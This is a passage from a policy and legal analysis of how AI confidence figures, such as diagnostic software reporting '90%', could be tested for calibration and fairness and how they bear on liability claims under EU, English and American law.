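Errors in the reference diagnoses can make a good system look bad. ISO/IEC warn that in fields such as medicine, experts may label the same case differently. Suppose the reference diagnosis is wrong for 5% of images, and the software's 90% reports really are right 90% of the time. The two will agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.86.

Mistakes in the test data would make the software seem overconfident by four points. A provider with a five-point tolerance would therefore need very reliable reference diagnoses, or an estimate of their error rate.

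The independent body also has to check that the "new cases" in part 2 involve new people as well as new images. ISO/IEC give the example of a program that distinguishes native from non-native Spanish speakers. If recordings of one person appear in both the training and the test data, the program may recognise the voice and seem better than it is. Two X-rays of the same child could cause the same problem if one is in the training data and the other in the test data.

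### A tolerance that reflects harm

A five-point error can be harmless at one confidence level and serious at another. Suppose a missed fracture does r times as much harm as an unneeded second scan. Sending home a child whose risk of a fracture is q causes an expected harm of q × r, and scanning the child again causes an expected harm of 1 − q. These are equal when

q = 1 ÷ (1 + r).

If r is 5.67, meaning that a missed fracture is 5.67 times as harmful as an unneeded scan, a child should be scanned again when the risk of fracture is above 15%. A report of "no fracture, 90%" implies a risk of 10%, so the child can go home, and that is still the right decision if the reported confidence is up to five points too high. If the true risk were 20%, sending home 1,000 such children would miss 200 fractures, which is as harmful as about 1,130 unneeded scans. Scanning them all again would cause only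 800 unneeded scans.

A report of 99% could be 14 points too high before the decision changed, while a report of 86% would have room for only one point of error. A single tolerance for every confidence level would therefore be too strict for some reports and too lax for others.

The value of r is a judgment about harm, and people disagree about it. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites estimates from criminal justice that missing a future offender is between 2.6 and more than 15 times worse than mistakenly labeling someone high-risk. That range would put the dividing line anywhere from 28% down to 6%. Under the draft, the provider chooses the tolerance, so an authority should ask for the value of r behind it and compare it with what doctors and patients think.

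### How many cases a test needs

Suppose the software claims 90% and is really right 85% of the time. The usual test has 5% significance, which means that a calibrated system fails 5% of the time, and 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the error. With c for the claimed rate and t for the true rate, the number of cases needed at that confidence level is

n = [1.96 × √(c(1 − c)) + 0.84 × √(t(1 − t))]² ÷ (c − t)².

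For 90% and 85%, this is (0.588 + 0.300)² ÷ 0.0025, or about 316 cases.

| Claimed | True | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 86 |
| 90% | 85% | 316 |
| 90% | 87.5% | 1,201 |
| 60% | 55% | 761 |

Halving the error that the test should detect roughly quadruples the number of cases required. Testing reports near the middle of the scale also requires more cases than testing reports near the top.

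To check the 90% reports for ten groups of children, the provider needs about 3,160 cases in which the software reported about 90% confidence. If the software reports that level for 40% of children, the provider has to collect about 7,900 X-rays.

Ten tests also produce more false alarms than one. If a perfectly calibrated system has a 5% chance of failing each test by bad luck, it has a 40% chance of failing at least one of the ten. A standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. This raises the requirement to 523 cases per group, or 5,230 in all.

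A provider can pass the usual test because it has too few cases, as with small grades of borrowers. A stricter rule requires the provider to show that its calibration error is no more than five points. If 45 of 50 outputs are right, the 95% interval runs from about 79% to 96%, which doesn't rule out a larger error, so the provider fails until it collects more cases. With 363 cases, a system whose true accuracy is 90% has an 80% chance of passing.

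If the stricter rule applied to every group, a perfectly calibrated system with an 80% chance of passing in each of ten groups would pass in all ten only 11% of the time. To raise that to 82%, the provider would need about 693 cases per group, or 6,930 in all. The draft therefore applies the stricter rule only to all cases combined. For single groups it uses the usual test, and failing leads to a correction or a warning rather than a ban.

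All these figures assume independent errors, so the provider needs more cases if many of the images came from one faulty scanner.

### Who holds the cases and when to test again

Under the AI Act, providers assess their own systems for credit scoring and most other listed uses, so part 5 would be the largest change to current practice. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) gives an economic argument for this change. In its model, a vendor decides how open its system is to inspection and how much effort to put into preventing harm. A customer then decides how closely to monitor the system, and a regulator can impose a penalty only if there is evidence. Once the vendor meets the visible requirement, more openness brings no more sales and makes penalties more likely, so the vendor stops there. Burnat and Davidson call the result proxy compliance if the vendor also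 puts less effort into preventing harm than would be best for society.

In their worked example, the chance of harm is 60% if the vendor does nothing. It falls to 37% when customers find it hard to switch vendors and nobody outside can audit the system. Easier switching reduces it to 27%, and adding independent audits reduces it to zero. The authors chose the inputs for illustration, so the percentages are not forecasts. Their general result is that strong enough independent audit rights work however hard it is for customers to switch. Burnat and Davidson add that an audit mainly for show contributes little, so the body in part 5 must not depend on providers for its income.

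Part 6 requires a new test each year and after relevant changes, such as a new model version, a new scanner or, for a chatbot, a new prompt. Between tests, a hospital could check a sample of results itself. Suppose it follows up 100 results that the software reported with 90% confidence each quarter and asks for a full retest if 16 or more are wrong. If accuracy on such results has dropped to 85%, the hospital has a 43% chance of noticing in any one quarter and about a 90% chance within a year. If the software is still calibrated, the hospital has about a 15% chance of requesting an unnecessary retest during the year.

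Retests can also delay improvements. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, warn that laws requiring a lot of manual work for each release slow updates, including those that correct serious faults. One solution is to let a provider release an urgent correction immediately and hide the confidence figures until it has retested them.

### Why require it

The best argument for the clause is that it makes an existing claim checkable. A provider that displays "90%" is already making a claim about its product, and anyone with enough new cases can test it. Guha and colleagues argue that a system's expected accuracy, probability of error or confidence is more informative to a buyer or a doctor than a description of how the developer built it. Researchers still understand too little about how training data and design affect a model's behaviour for such a description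 to be a good guide.

Testing by group also reveals when the same score means different things for different groups. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) point out in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that a decision-maker who knows that a score of 80% means 80% for one group and 65% for another has a reason to treat people with the same score differently because of their group.

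Supporters may also say that calibrated figures help people oversee a system, since a reviewer can start with the least certain outputs. The clause would make the figures more trustworthy, but people might still use them badly, as the radiologists did in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues.

### Calibration and equal error rates

The most technical objection is that calibration conflicts with another common idea of fairness, that a system should make each kind of error at the same rate in every group. In an example with two groups of 100 patients, the software gives each patient a risk of either 80% or 20% and flags those at 80%.

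| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 50 | 32 |
| Given a risk of 80% | 50, of whom 40 have it | 20, of whom 16 have it |
| Given a risk of 20% | 50, of whom 10 have it | 80, of whom 16 have it |
| Sick patients missed | 10 of 50 (20%) | 16 of 32 (50%) |
| Healthy patients flagged | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 68 (6%) |

The software is perfectly calibrated in both groups, yet it misses half the sick patients in group B and only a fifth of those in group A. Chouldechova shows why with one equation. If p is the share of a group with the disease, v the share of flagged patients who have it, and m the share of sick patients missed, then

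share of healthy patients flagged = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − v) ÷ v × (1 − m).

If v is the same in two groups and p is different, at least one of the two error rates must differ between the groups. To bring both error rates in group B to 20%, the software would have to flag about 26 sick patients and 14 healthy ones. Then 65% of the flagged patients would have the disease, compared with 80% in group A.

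Kleinberg and colleagues prove a similar result for average scores. In the example, sick patients receive an average score of 68% in group A and 50% in group B. A score that is calibrated in both groups can have the same average for sick patients across groups, and the same average for healthy patients across groups, only if the system predicts perfectly or the disease is equally common in both groups. They also prove that a system can come close to meeting all these conditions only if one of those two situations nearly holds.

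The best-known real case is COMPAS, software that estimates whether defendants in American courts will reoffend. ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Its defenders replied that it was calibrated for both groups. Chouldechova found that the scores were roughly calibrated and the error rates were unequal, in data where 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended.

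The proofs show that an authority generally cannot demand both calibration and equal error rates. They do not show that a calibration requirement alone is impossible to meet. They also expose a gap in the draft. In the table, the software reports 80% confidence in its output for every patient and is right for 80% of each group, so a report that followed part 3 would show no difference between the groups. Part 3 should therefore also require separate results for each kind of output, and the shares of sick people and of healthy people the system gets wrong in each group. This would add almost no work, since the provider already has the cases.

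Someone would still have to decide which difference matters more. Chouldechova analyses uses in which a high score brings a harsher penalty, so people wrongly rated high-risk suffer most. In the medical example, the main harm is to sick patients the software misses. Discrimination law and the system's purpose are a better basis for that decision than a general clause on calibration.

### Other objections

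A system that uselessly reports the same confidence for every case can pass a calibration test, and fairness tests may not catch it either. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that if a disease is equally common in both groups, giving everyone the same average score satisfies all their fairness conditions. The draft therefore requires providers to report separation, but it sets no minimum because an honest system cannot separate cases that really are equally difficult.

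Providers may also try to raise their scores without improving their systems, for instance by making confidence reports less informative or refusing hard cases. The draft would require them to report results at each confidence level, how well confidence separates correct from incorrect answers, and how often the system abstains, so improving one figure this way would visibly worsen another. Keeping the test cases secret prevents providers from preparing for them. But providers would still have little reason to exceed the pass mark.

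For some outputs there is no agreed right answer. Li, Yi and Chen (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, argue that accuracy means agreement with a fixed set of accepted answers, while many questions put to language models are open or contested. Concentrating on accuracy can then make users more certain than they should be. Asking experts to grade the answers doesn't always help. Suppose two lawyers each accept 90% of a model's contract summaries and agree with each other on 85%. If they had judged independently, they would have agreed on 82% by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is

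(0.85 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.17,

where 1 is perfect agreement. With such poor agreement, "90% confidence" in a summary has no testable meaning, and the provider should not display it. The provider could still test narrower claims, such as whether the summary gives the correct termination date.

Populations change, and part 6 may catch the change too late. Suppose the wrist software is calibrated in a clinic where 20% of children have a fracture, and another clinic uses it where 40% do. If fractures look the same in both places, the odds of a fracture for any given report rise by the same factor as the clinic's overall odds, which go from 1:4 to 2:3. A 10% risk becomes about 23%, so reports of "no fracture, 90%" are right only about 77% of the time. A provider can publish this correction in advance for a range of fracture rates, so that a new clinic can use it from the first day. The correction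 fails if the new clinic also sees different kinds of fracture, so it still needs its own check.

The cost would fall hardest on small providers. If a specialist charges €30 to read an image, reference diagnoses for 3,160 images cost about €95,000, however many customers the provider has. Guha and colleagues note that a disclosure rule can become so expensive that it works like a licence or a ban. They also point to American securities law, which has lighter requirements for smaller companies. Lighter requirements make less sense in medicine, where a small company's error harms a patient as much as a large one's. Sharing the cost would be better. If ten providers paid for one set of images, each would pay about €9,500, although the independent body would have to replace the cases regularly to keep them secret.

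Finally, regulators may be unable to verify what providers report. Guha and colleagues compare AI disclosures with American food labels. The authorities stopped testing random samples of food, and a government watchdog concluded in 1994 that the accuracy of about 500,000 labels would depend largely on the food industry. Governments have struggled even to describe their own AI systems. After a 2020 order to list their uses of AI, at most half of the US federal agencies known to use it did so publicly. Part 5 reduces the burden on regulators but does not remove it, because someone has to pay and supervise the independent body. Notified bodies could fill that role for medical devices, but credit scoring has no equivalent, so authorities would have to create one or give the task to financial supervisors.

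### Three designs

The draft combines a pass mark with a duty to publish results. Lawmakers could instead adopt only one of these, or limit the duty to providers that use confidence figures.

| Design | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory threshold | Gives a clear result that an authority can enforce | Needs a limit that suits every use, and many cases for each group |
| Mandatory disclosure of test results | Works with any number of cases, because the intervals show how much is uncertain | Depends on readers who understand the results and someone who verifies them |
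| Duty only if the provider displays or relies on confidence | Costs nothing for systems that do not use confidence | Encourages providers to remove useful figures |

A single threshold for all high-risk systems would be hard to justify, because the right tolerance depends on the harm an error causes. Thresholds make more sense for a specific use where people agree on the decision and outcomes are plentiful, such as predicting loan defaults.

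Disclosure needs no common limit, but the law should specify when a company may answer "not applicable". Fleurence and colleagues offer an optional score for complete reporting, in which "not applicable" earns the same three points as "clearly reported". That is reasonable for researchers who must justify leaving something out and whose work other researchers review. A company under commercial pressure might choose "not applicable" whenever it could.

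A conditional duty supplies such a rule. If a product shows a percentage, the provider must test that percentage. The duty must also apply when a system "relies on" confidence, because a system can use confidence without showing it. The retinal screening software displays no probability, and the lender's applicants saw only the word "uncertain". The duty should also cover fixed labels such as "high confidence", or a provider could avoid it by replacing "90%" with words.

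A provider might remove an accurate and useful figure to save the cost of testing it. This loss is probably smaller than the harm from untested figures, and an authority could require a confidence report for uses where staff clearly need one. The most practical approach is to require disclosure from every provider that displays or relies on confidence, and add thresholds later for uses where published results show what good systems can achieve.

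## What a confidence report does in a liability claim

Testing before sale can reduce errors, but some patients will still be harmed and seek compensation. Suppose a woman arrives at an emergency department with a sudden headache. Software reads her brain scan and displays "no bleeding, 62%". The doctor accepts this and sends her home without asking a radiologist to look at the scan. She does have a bleed, which causes lasting brain damage. She can sue the software's maker, the hospital and the doctor, and the 62% is evidence in each claim.

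### What the 62% proves

The figure is most damaging to the doctor. Read as a probability, it leaves a 38% chance of a bleed. Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care, and American courts often assess it with the Learned Hand formula, which Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, applies to AI. A person is negligent if

B < P × L,

where B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of harm and L the size of the loss. If an undetected bleed causes $500,000 of harm, a 38% risk amounts to an expected loss of $190,000. A second reading that costs $100 would be worthwhile even if it caught only one bleed in ten.

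A report of 97% would not fully excuse the doctor either. The remaining 3% risk carries an expected loss of $15,000, so the same weak second reading would save $1,500 on average. When the possible harm is this serious, a doctor can have good reason to check even when the reported confidence is high.

The claim against the hospital depends on the hospital's rules. If it let doctors discharge patients on any "no bleeding" output, it ignored warnings that the software routinely gave. If it required a radiologist to look at every scan with confidence below 90%, that rule strengthens the hospital's defence and weakens that of the doctor who broke it.

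The 62% figure is weakest as evidence against the maker. One missed bleed cannot show that the figure was wrong, and the maker can say that it disclosed the uncertainty. The patient would do better to ask for records of similar cases. If the software was right in only 40% of the cases where it reported 62% confidence, the figure was misleading. She could also argue that the design was flawed, even if the 62% was accurate, because the software should have abstained at that confidence level instead of displaying "no bleeding".

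She would still have to show that the fault made a difference. If the screen showed 62% when the correct figure was 50%, the doctor who sent her home might have done the same at 50%. The fault's effect is easier to prove if the screen showed 97% when the correct figure was 62%.

### If the screen had shown something else

| Display | Maker | Hospital | Doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No bleeding, 62%" | Disclosed doubt, but may have to defend the design | Needed a rule for low figures | Has to explain why she did not check |
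| "No bleeding, 97%" | In trouble if such reports are right much less often | Should have checked the figure on its own patients | Better placed, unless the symptoms pointed to a bleed |
| "No bleeding" | Cannot point to a warning about this patient | Has only general error rates to rely on | Had no specific warning |
| "No bleeding, 60%", as on every scan | Gave no useful warning | Should have noticed that the figure never changes | Can say the figure told her nothing |

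If the software calculated 62% confidence and the maker chose not to display it, the maker would have a much harder time defending that decision, because its own records would show that it withheld information the doctor needed.

The constant 60% could still pass a calibration test, so the patient's expert should also measure separation.

### When software is defective under EU law

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (European Union, 2024), applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The 1985 directive still covers older products. The new directive's explanatory introduction, in the text published by the Council of the European Union, treats a substantially modified product as new, so a software update that substantially modifies an older product may bring it under the new rules.

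Under the directive, the patient has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. She does not have to prove carelessness. Software counts as a product even when the maker supplies it over the internet, but information does not. A maker might therefore argue that "62%" is only information. That argument is probably weak for diagnostic software, since the figure comes from running the program.

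The directive covers death, injury, and damage to private property or data. It does not cover financial loss or discrimination on its own, so the loan applicants labelled "uncertain" in the earlier example could not claim under it.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect, or that the law requires. Courts must consider how the maker presents the product, including its labelling and instructions, and probably what appears on the screen. People will expect more safety when the screen shows 97% confidence than when it shows 62%. But a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and a maker cannot avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect, so attaching a low confidence figure to every output should not protect the maker either.

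Courts also consider foreseeable misuse, such as lapses in concentration. One can easily foresee a tired doctor reading "no bleeding" and overlooking the small number beside it.

### Evidence and presumptions

Once the patient has presented enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The order can cover new documents that the maker has to compile from existing records, so the patient could ask for a table of all reports near 62% and the outcome of each case. This helps only if the maker recorded outcomes.

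The court presumes that the product is defective in any of these situations:

- The maker fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, such as a duty to log how it operates.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage.

The AI Act does not require a calibration test, so the lack of one would not by itself trigger the second presumption. False instructions about what the percentage means might trigger it. A single wrong report at 62% confidence is not an obvious malfunction, because that figure already implies that the report could be wrong.

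A further presumption applies in complex cases. If the patient faces excessive difficulty in proving the defect or the causal link, she need only show that it is likely. The directive's introduction gives machine learning and innovative medical devices as examples of complexity, and says that a claimant need not explain how the AI system works.

The patient would need evidence about the software itself, such as poor results on similar patients, to show that a defect is likely. The remaining 38% would not show this, because it is the chance that one output is wrong, and sound software also makes mistakes. The maker may rebut any of these presumptions, and good calibration results on similar patients would help it.

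### Defects nobody could have discovered

A maker can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, even with the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge accessible at the time. What the maker knew doesn't matter. Comparing a system's reported confidence with its actual results is an old and simple method, so this defence should fail if a few hundred past cases would have revealed the defect. The defence is more plausible when the defect affects a rare group of patients on whom nobody had enough data.

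Member states can withhold this defence. They may keep existing national rules that exclude it if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026, or introduce new ones for specific types of product where the public interest justifies it.

Makers are normally not liable for defects that arise after sale, but they remain liable if the cause is software under their control, including updates or the lack of an update needed for safety. If calibration gets worse after sale, a maker that can update its software will therefore struggle to avoid liability by blaming a change in the patients. Patients generally have ten years to bring a claim, and up to 25 if the injury is slow to appear, so makers should keep test results for every version.

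If the software is defective, displaying 62% confidence does not shift the maker's liability to the doctor. The maker owes the patient the same amount even if the doctor also made a mistake, and no contract can limit that liability. National law may still let the maker recover some of the money from the hospital.

### Claims against the hospital and the doctor

The Product Liability Directive mainly covers manufacturers and suppliers. Hospitals and doctors who use a product remain subject to national law. However, a hospital that substantially modifies software and puts it into service can become liable as its manufacturer.

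In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a directive to help victims with fault-based claims. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive* page, it would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and presume a causal link unless the defendant rebutted it. In February 2025, the Commission announced plans to drop the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement" (Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025)). It formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025.

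The withdrawal may matter less for this patient than it seems. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, points out that the proposal assumed a clinician acting on AI advice raised no special difficulty for liability law. Berz disagrees, because a clinician often cannot question the advice.

Berz analyses English law, under which a doctor is not negligent if she follows a practice that a responsible body of doctors accepts, provided the practice is logical. Berz argues that a doctor has good support for relying on a tool endorsed by a body such as England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence. If such a tool makes a high-confidence recommendation within its intended scope, a reasonable doctor should at least consider it. By the same reasoning, if the tool reports 62% confidence, she has less reason to defer to it, and if she does defer, she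 has more reason to record why.

Berz thinks a doctor learns too little from a bare score such as "malignancy risk: 0.72". A better display would add the features behind the estimate, a range of uncertainty and a warning if the patient is unlike those in the training data. If the woman in the example had an unusual condition, that warning could have been more useful than the percentage.

English courts can draw conclusions against a party that fails to preserve or disclose evidence under its control. If a hospital did not save the 62% confidence report, a court might therefore assume that the report would have hurt the hospital's case.

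Proving the cause can still be difficult. English courts have considered whether it is enough that a fault more than doubled the risk. Suppose software with inflated confidence figures leads doctors to miss 30 bleeds in a large group of patients, and accurate figures would have reduced this to 12. The chance that the inflated figures caused any one of the missed bleeds is

(30 − 12) ÷ 30 = 60%,

which is more likely than not. If accurate figures would have left 20 missed bleeds, the chance is only 33%. Berz warns that judges are reluctant to accept such statistics in place of evidence about the individual patient.

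### American law

In the United States, the patient could sue the maker for negligence or for failing to warn about a danger. Under the learned intermediary rule, makers of prescription drugs and devices generally have to warn the doctor rather than the patient, because the law expects the doctor to weigh the warning for the patient.

The 62% on the doctor's screen could count as part of that warning. A 97% figure that the maker knew was inflated would instead mislead the doctor, whose judgment the rule relies on. The rule also fits poorly when no doctor makes a judgment, as with the retinal screening software described earlier. The law firm Crowell & Moring warns in *Shifting Liability* that makers could lose this defence for some uses of AI. It adds that American courts have not traditionally treated pure software as a product, and that the question remains open for healthcare AI.

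Contracts can also help a maker's defence. Hogan Lovells' *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* gives the example of *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation*, in which a software licence left the clinic with final responsibility for interpreting scans. The law firm also suggests that makers describe AI tools as an adjunct to medical judgment. A low confidence figure fits that description, whether or not anyone has tested the figure.

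Law professor David Simon told Medical Economics (2025) that early AI suits will probably resemble traditional device cases, in which patients mainly sue manufacturers. He expects doctors to face claims when a device works properly but they depart from the standard of care in using it. On that view, the case depends on whether the 62% was accurate. If it was, the doctor's decision becomes the main issue.

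Courts have limited experience to draw on. In a Stanford University policy brief, Guha and Mello reviewed 803 cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries from AI and other software, including cases outside health care. Congress has not settled the matter either. In autumn 2026, senators from both parties pushed for civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced AI, as Law360 reported in *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. They focused on misuse, such as cyberattacks by AI agents, rather than on errors such as misread scans.

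### Rulings on what chatbots told people

The clearest ruling on reliance on an AI system's answer is a Canadian one, the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). A customer whose grandmother had died asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares. The chatbot replied that he could apply for one within 90 days of buying a ticket. A linked page on the same website correctly stated that the airline did not accept applications after travel.

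The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, which requires that someone carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement and that another person reasonably relied on it and was harmed as a result. The airline had argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told customers. The tribunal rejected this because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and customers did not have to check one part of the site against another. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, accepting the customer's figure for the reduced fare because the airline had not shown what that fare would have been.

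The chatbot expressed no doubt about its answer. If it had added "62% sure", the airline could have argued that the customer was unreasonable to book without checking. The decision comes from a small-claims tribunal and does not bind other courts, but its reasoning would help a claimant who received a wrong answer stated without doubt.

An American case went the other way, partly because of warnings. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it invented an accusation of embezzlement against the radio host Mark Walters. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 on three independent grounds (Tedone, 2026, *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*). Goldman quotes the court's reasoning in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*. First, the journalist knew from experience that ChatGPT could invent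 things and had seen repeated disclaimers, so a reasonable reader in his position would not have taken the output as fact. Second, the court held that OpenAI was not negligent merely because it knew its model could make mistakes. Third, Walters admitted that he had suffered no actual damage.

A standing disclaimer resembles the tool that reports 60% about everything, because it gives the same warning whether the answer is right or wrong. Goldman observes that if such disclaimers are enough to defeat liability, this kind of lawsuit has no future. The ruling may be narrower than that, since the court relied heavily on what this journalist knew. A claim might be stronger if the reader lacked his experience.

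In July 2026 a court refused to dismiss activist Robby Starbuck's defamation suit against Google over false AI statements, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). The decision did not settle whether Google is liable. Stan (2026) reports in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* that courts have also refused to extend Section 230 to chatbots. That law protects online companies from liability for what other people post.

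A pending case is closer to the medical example. A Florida pastor has sued OpenAI in California, alleging that dangerous medical advice from ChatGPT led him to delay care until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lung (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). The learned intermediary rule would be hard to apply because there was no doctor between him and the chatbot, and any confidence or doubt expressed in its answers would have reached him directly.

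### How mock jurors judge radiologists

Juries decide many American malpractice cases, so their view of AI affects what a confidence report is worth as evidence. Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested this in a randomised study that appeared in the journal *NEJM AI* in 2025. More than 1,300 members of the public considered two hypothetical cases in which a radiologist had missed something, a brain bleed in one and an abnormality in the chest in the other. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) gives these results for the brain bleed:

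| What participants learned | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | just over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it, plus the AI's false omission rate | about 33% |
| AI found the bleed | nearly 75% |

The false omission rate is the share of the AI's negative results that are wrong. When participants learned this rate, about one in six moved to the radiologist's side. Bernstein thinks people tend to regard AI as nearly perfect, and sympathise more with a radiologist who contradicts it once they know it makes errors. This explains the effect less well when the AI and the radiologist agreed. In those cases, a low error rate may have made the bleed seem hard to spot.

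A false omission rate describes all negative results together. A statement such as "This AI is wrong in 1% of negative results" makes a missed bleed look like bad luck. A confidence figure for the individual scan, such as "the AI was only 62% sure about this patient", could have the opposite effect and make the miss look like carelessness, but the study did not test this.

How many times the radiologist reads the scan also matters. The same team gave nearly 300 mock jurors another version of the brain bleed case, as Radiology Business reported in *Medical malpractice and AI*. 75% found fault when the radiologist had read the scan once, compared with 53% when she had read it twice.

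In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) asked German doctors and American and German laypeople to judge a fictional case. In it, a doctor accepted or rejected an AI system's advice on a chemotherapy dose, and the patient was harmed. The study included German doctors because judges, not juries, decide malpractice cases in Germany, and they rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. Participants rated how reasonable the fictional doctor's decision was on a scale from 1 to 7.

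When the AI recommended the standard dose, Americans gave an average rating of 5.45 to a doctor who accepted the advice and 4.74 to one who rejected it. The German doctors gave average ratings of 6.03 and 5.31. When the AI recommended a nonstandard dose, all three groups gave similar ratings to doctors who accepted the advice and doctors who rejected it. A doctor who worries about being sued therefore has some reason to follow AI advice that matches usual practice. None of the cases included a confidence figure, so the study can't show how low confidence would have to be before following the advice looked careless.

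The studies used short written cases, and most participants decided alone, whereas a real jury hears rival experts and discusses the evidence. The studies are therefore better evidence of an effect's direction than of its size in court.

### Blaming the person in charge

Some critics object to holding people responsible for machines they cannot properly supervise. Htin describes the human overseer as a "liability sponge" who absorbs the blame for a badly designed system. After a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the company settled with the victim's family, and prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. She had been streaming a television show, but Htin argues that people predictably lose attention when they watch a machine that usually works.

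The mock-juror results support part of this complaint. Radiologists who missed a bleed fared worst when the AI had found it. A doctor who makes an error by following the AI may also face a claim. A reported confidence of 62% weakens her defence because it proves that she had notice of the risk.

It is also unclear what a doctor can do with a low figure. Software may detect patterns that people cannot see, in which case she cannot verify its output. The radiologists tested by Agarwal and colleagues did worse when given uncertain probabilities, so a court that asks how a reasonable doctor would have interpreted the 62% may be assuming a skill that most doctors lack.

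This criticism is strongest when the overseer has no real alternative. In the example, the doctor could have asked a radiologist to check the scan, so it is fair to ask why she did not. If the hospital had no radiologist on duty, or if the software reported confidence below 70% on half of all scans and she had two minutes for each, the hospital should bear more of the blame.

Htin would put more duties on the companies. Those that use AI in high-stakes work should show staff when a system is outside the range of its training data, train staff to handle its failures, and sometimes require them to reach their own view before they see its output. Failing to provide these safeguards would itself be negligent, so a tool that displayed only "no bleeding" would expose the hospital to liability. If an injury was unexplained, Htin would presume the developer negligent unless it could show that it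 had followed a recognised risk-management process.

### What different rules reward

Liability rules also affect what makers display. Suppose a maker's software produces 1,000 reports that are each truly 95% reliable, so 50 are wrong. Most errors do little harm, and compensation averages €2,000 per error, or €100,000 in all. If the maker displays 69% instead of 95%, hospitals find the software less useful and the maker loses €30,000 in sales. If it displays no figure, it loses €10,000. Assume that the same 50 errors cause harm whatever the screen shows.

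| Rule | Maker's cost at an honest 95% | At an understated 69% | With no figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user pays if confidence was below 70%, otherwise the maker pays | €100,000 | **€30,000** | €110,000 |
| The maker pays for errors reported at 90% or more; in other cases the patient must prove negligence, and one in four succeeds | €100,000 | €55,000 | **€35,000** |
| The maker pays for every error | **€100,000** | €130,000 | €110,000 |

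Under the first rule, a low confidence report moves liability to the user, so the maker saves €70,000 by understating the system's confidence. The second rule treats a high confidence report as a warranty, which means the maker must pay if it turns out to be false, so displaying no report costs the maker least. Accurate reporting is the cheapest option for the maker only when liability does not depend on the report.

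Actual law is less mechanical than these rules, but it creates the same pressures. Makers have reason to issue general warnings after *Walters* and to avoid unqualified answers after *Moffatt*. They can respond without falsifying anything, by choosing a cautious scale, leaving known underconfidence uncorrected, or removing the percentage from the next version. The EU directive weakens the incentive to report low confidence, because a doctor's mistake does not reduce the maker's liability for a defective product. A low figure could still help the maker argue that the product was not defective.

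### Comparing the remedies

One remedy is to score a maker's reports over many cases and charge it for poor ones. An insurer could do this through the premium, using the Brier score. Reporting 69% when the true figure is 95% raises the average Brier penalty by 0.26², or 0.0676. Under the first rule in the table, the maker saves €70 per report by understating, so the charge would have to exceed

€70 ÷ 0.0676 ≈ €1,040

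for each full point of Brier penalty. But a case with a true confidence of 71% needs only a small push to fall below the 70% line. Reporting 69% would then add just €0.42 to the charge, while honest reporting would leave the maker with an expected €580 in compensation. Scoring therefore works badly if liability changes abruptly at a certain confidence level. It also pays the patient nothing.

Liability for miscalibration would compensate a patient if the tool's reported confidence was wrong by more than an agreed margin for similar patients, and a correct figure would probably have changed the doctor's decision. This targets misleading reports directly. It gives nothing to patients who are harmed even though the tool reported its uncertainty accurately, and a tool that reports 60% confidence in every case could escape liability. Patients from small groups would also struggle to find enough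 similar cases to show that the figure was wrong.

A safe harbour would protect makers that had tested their confidence reports. Htin points to a Texas law that gives developers a safe harbour if they follow the NIST risk framework or another nationally recognised one. That condition is too broad for confidence reports, because a company can follow the NIST framework without testing calibration. A better safe harbour would require recent test results on similar patients, including results for separation, and would protect the maker only against the claim that its confidence figure was misleading. EU member states could not add such a protection to product liability on their own, because the directive forbids them to depart from its rules.

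Under strict liability that ignores the confidence report, the maker would pay for every harmful error, even without proof of fault or a defect. This goes further than the EU directive. Burnat and Davidson find that liability tied to outcomes gives a vendor a reason to prevent harm even if the vendor controls most of the evidence about its system. Htin objects that strict liability could discourage innovation and open-source development. An exemption for free software outside commercial activity, like the one in the EU directive, would address part of the concern about open-source development.

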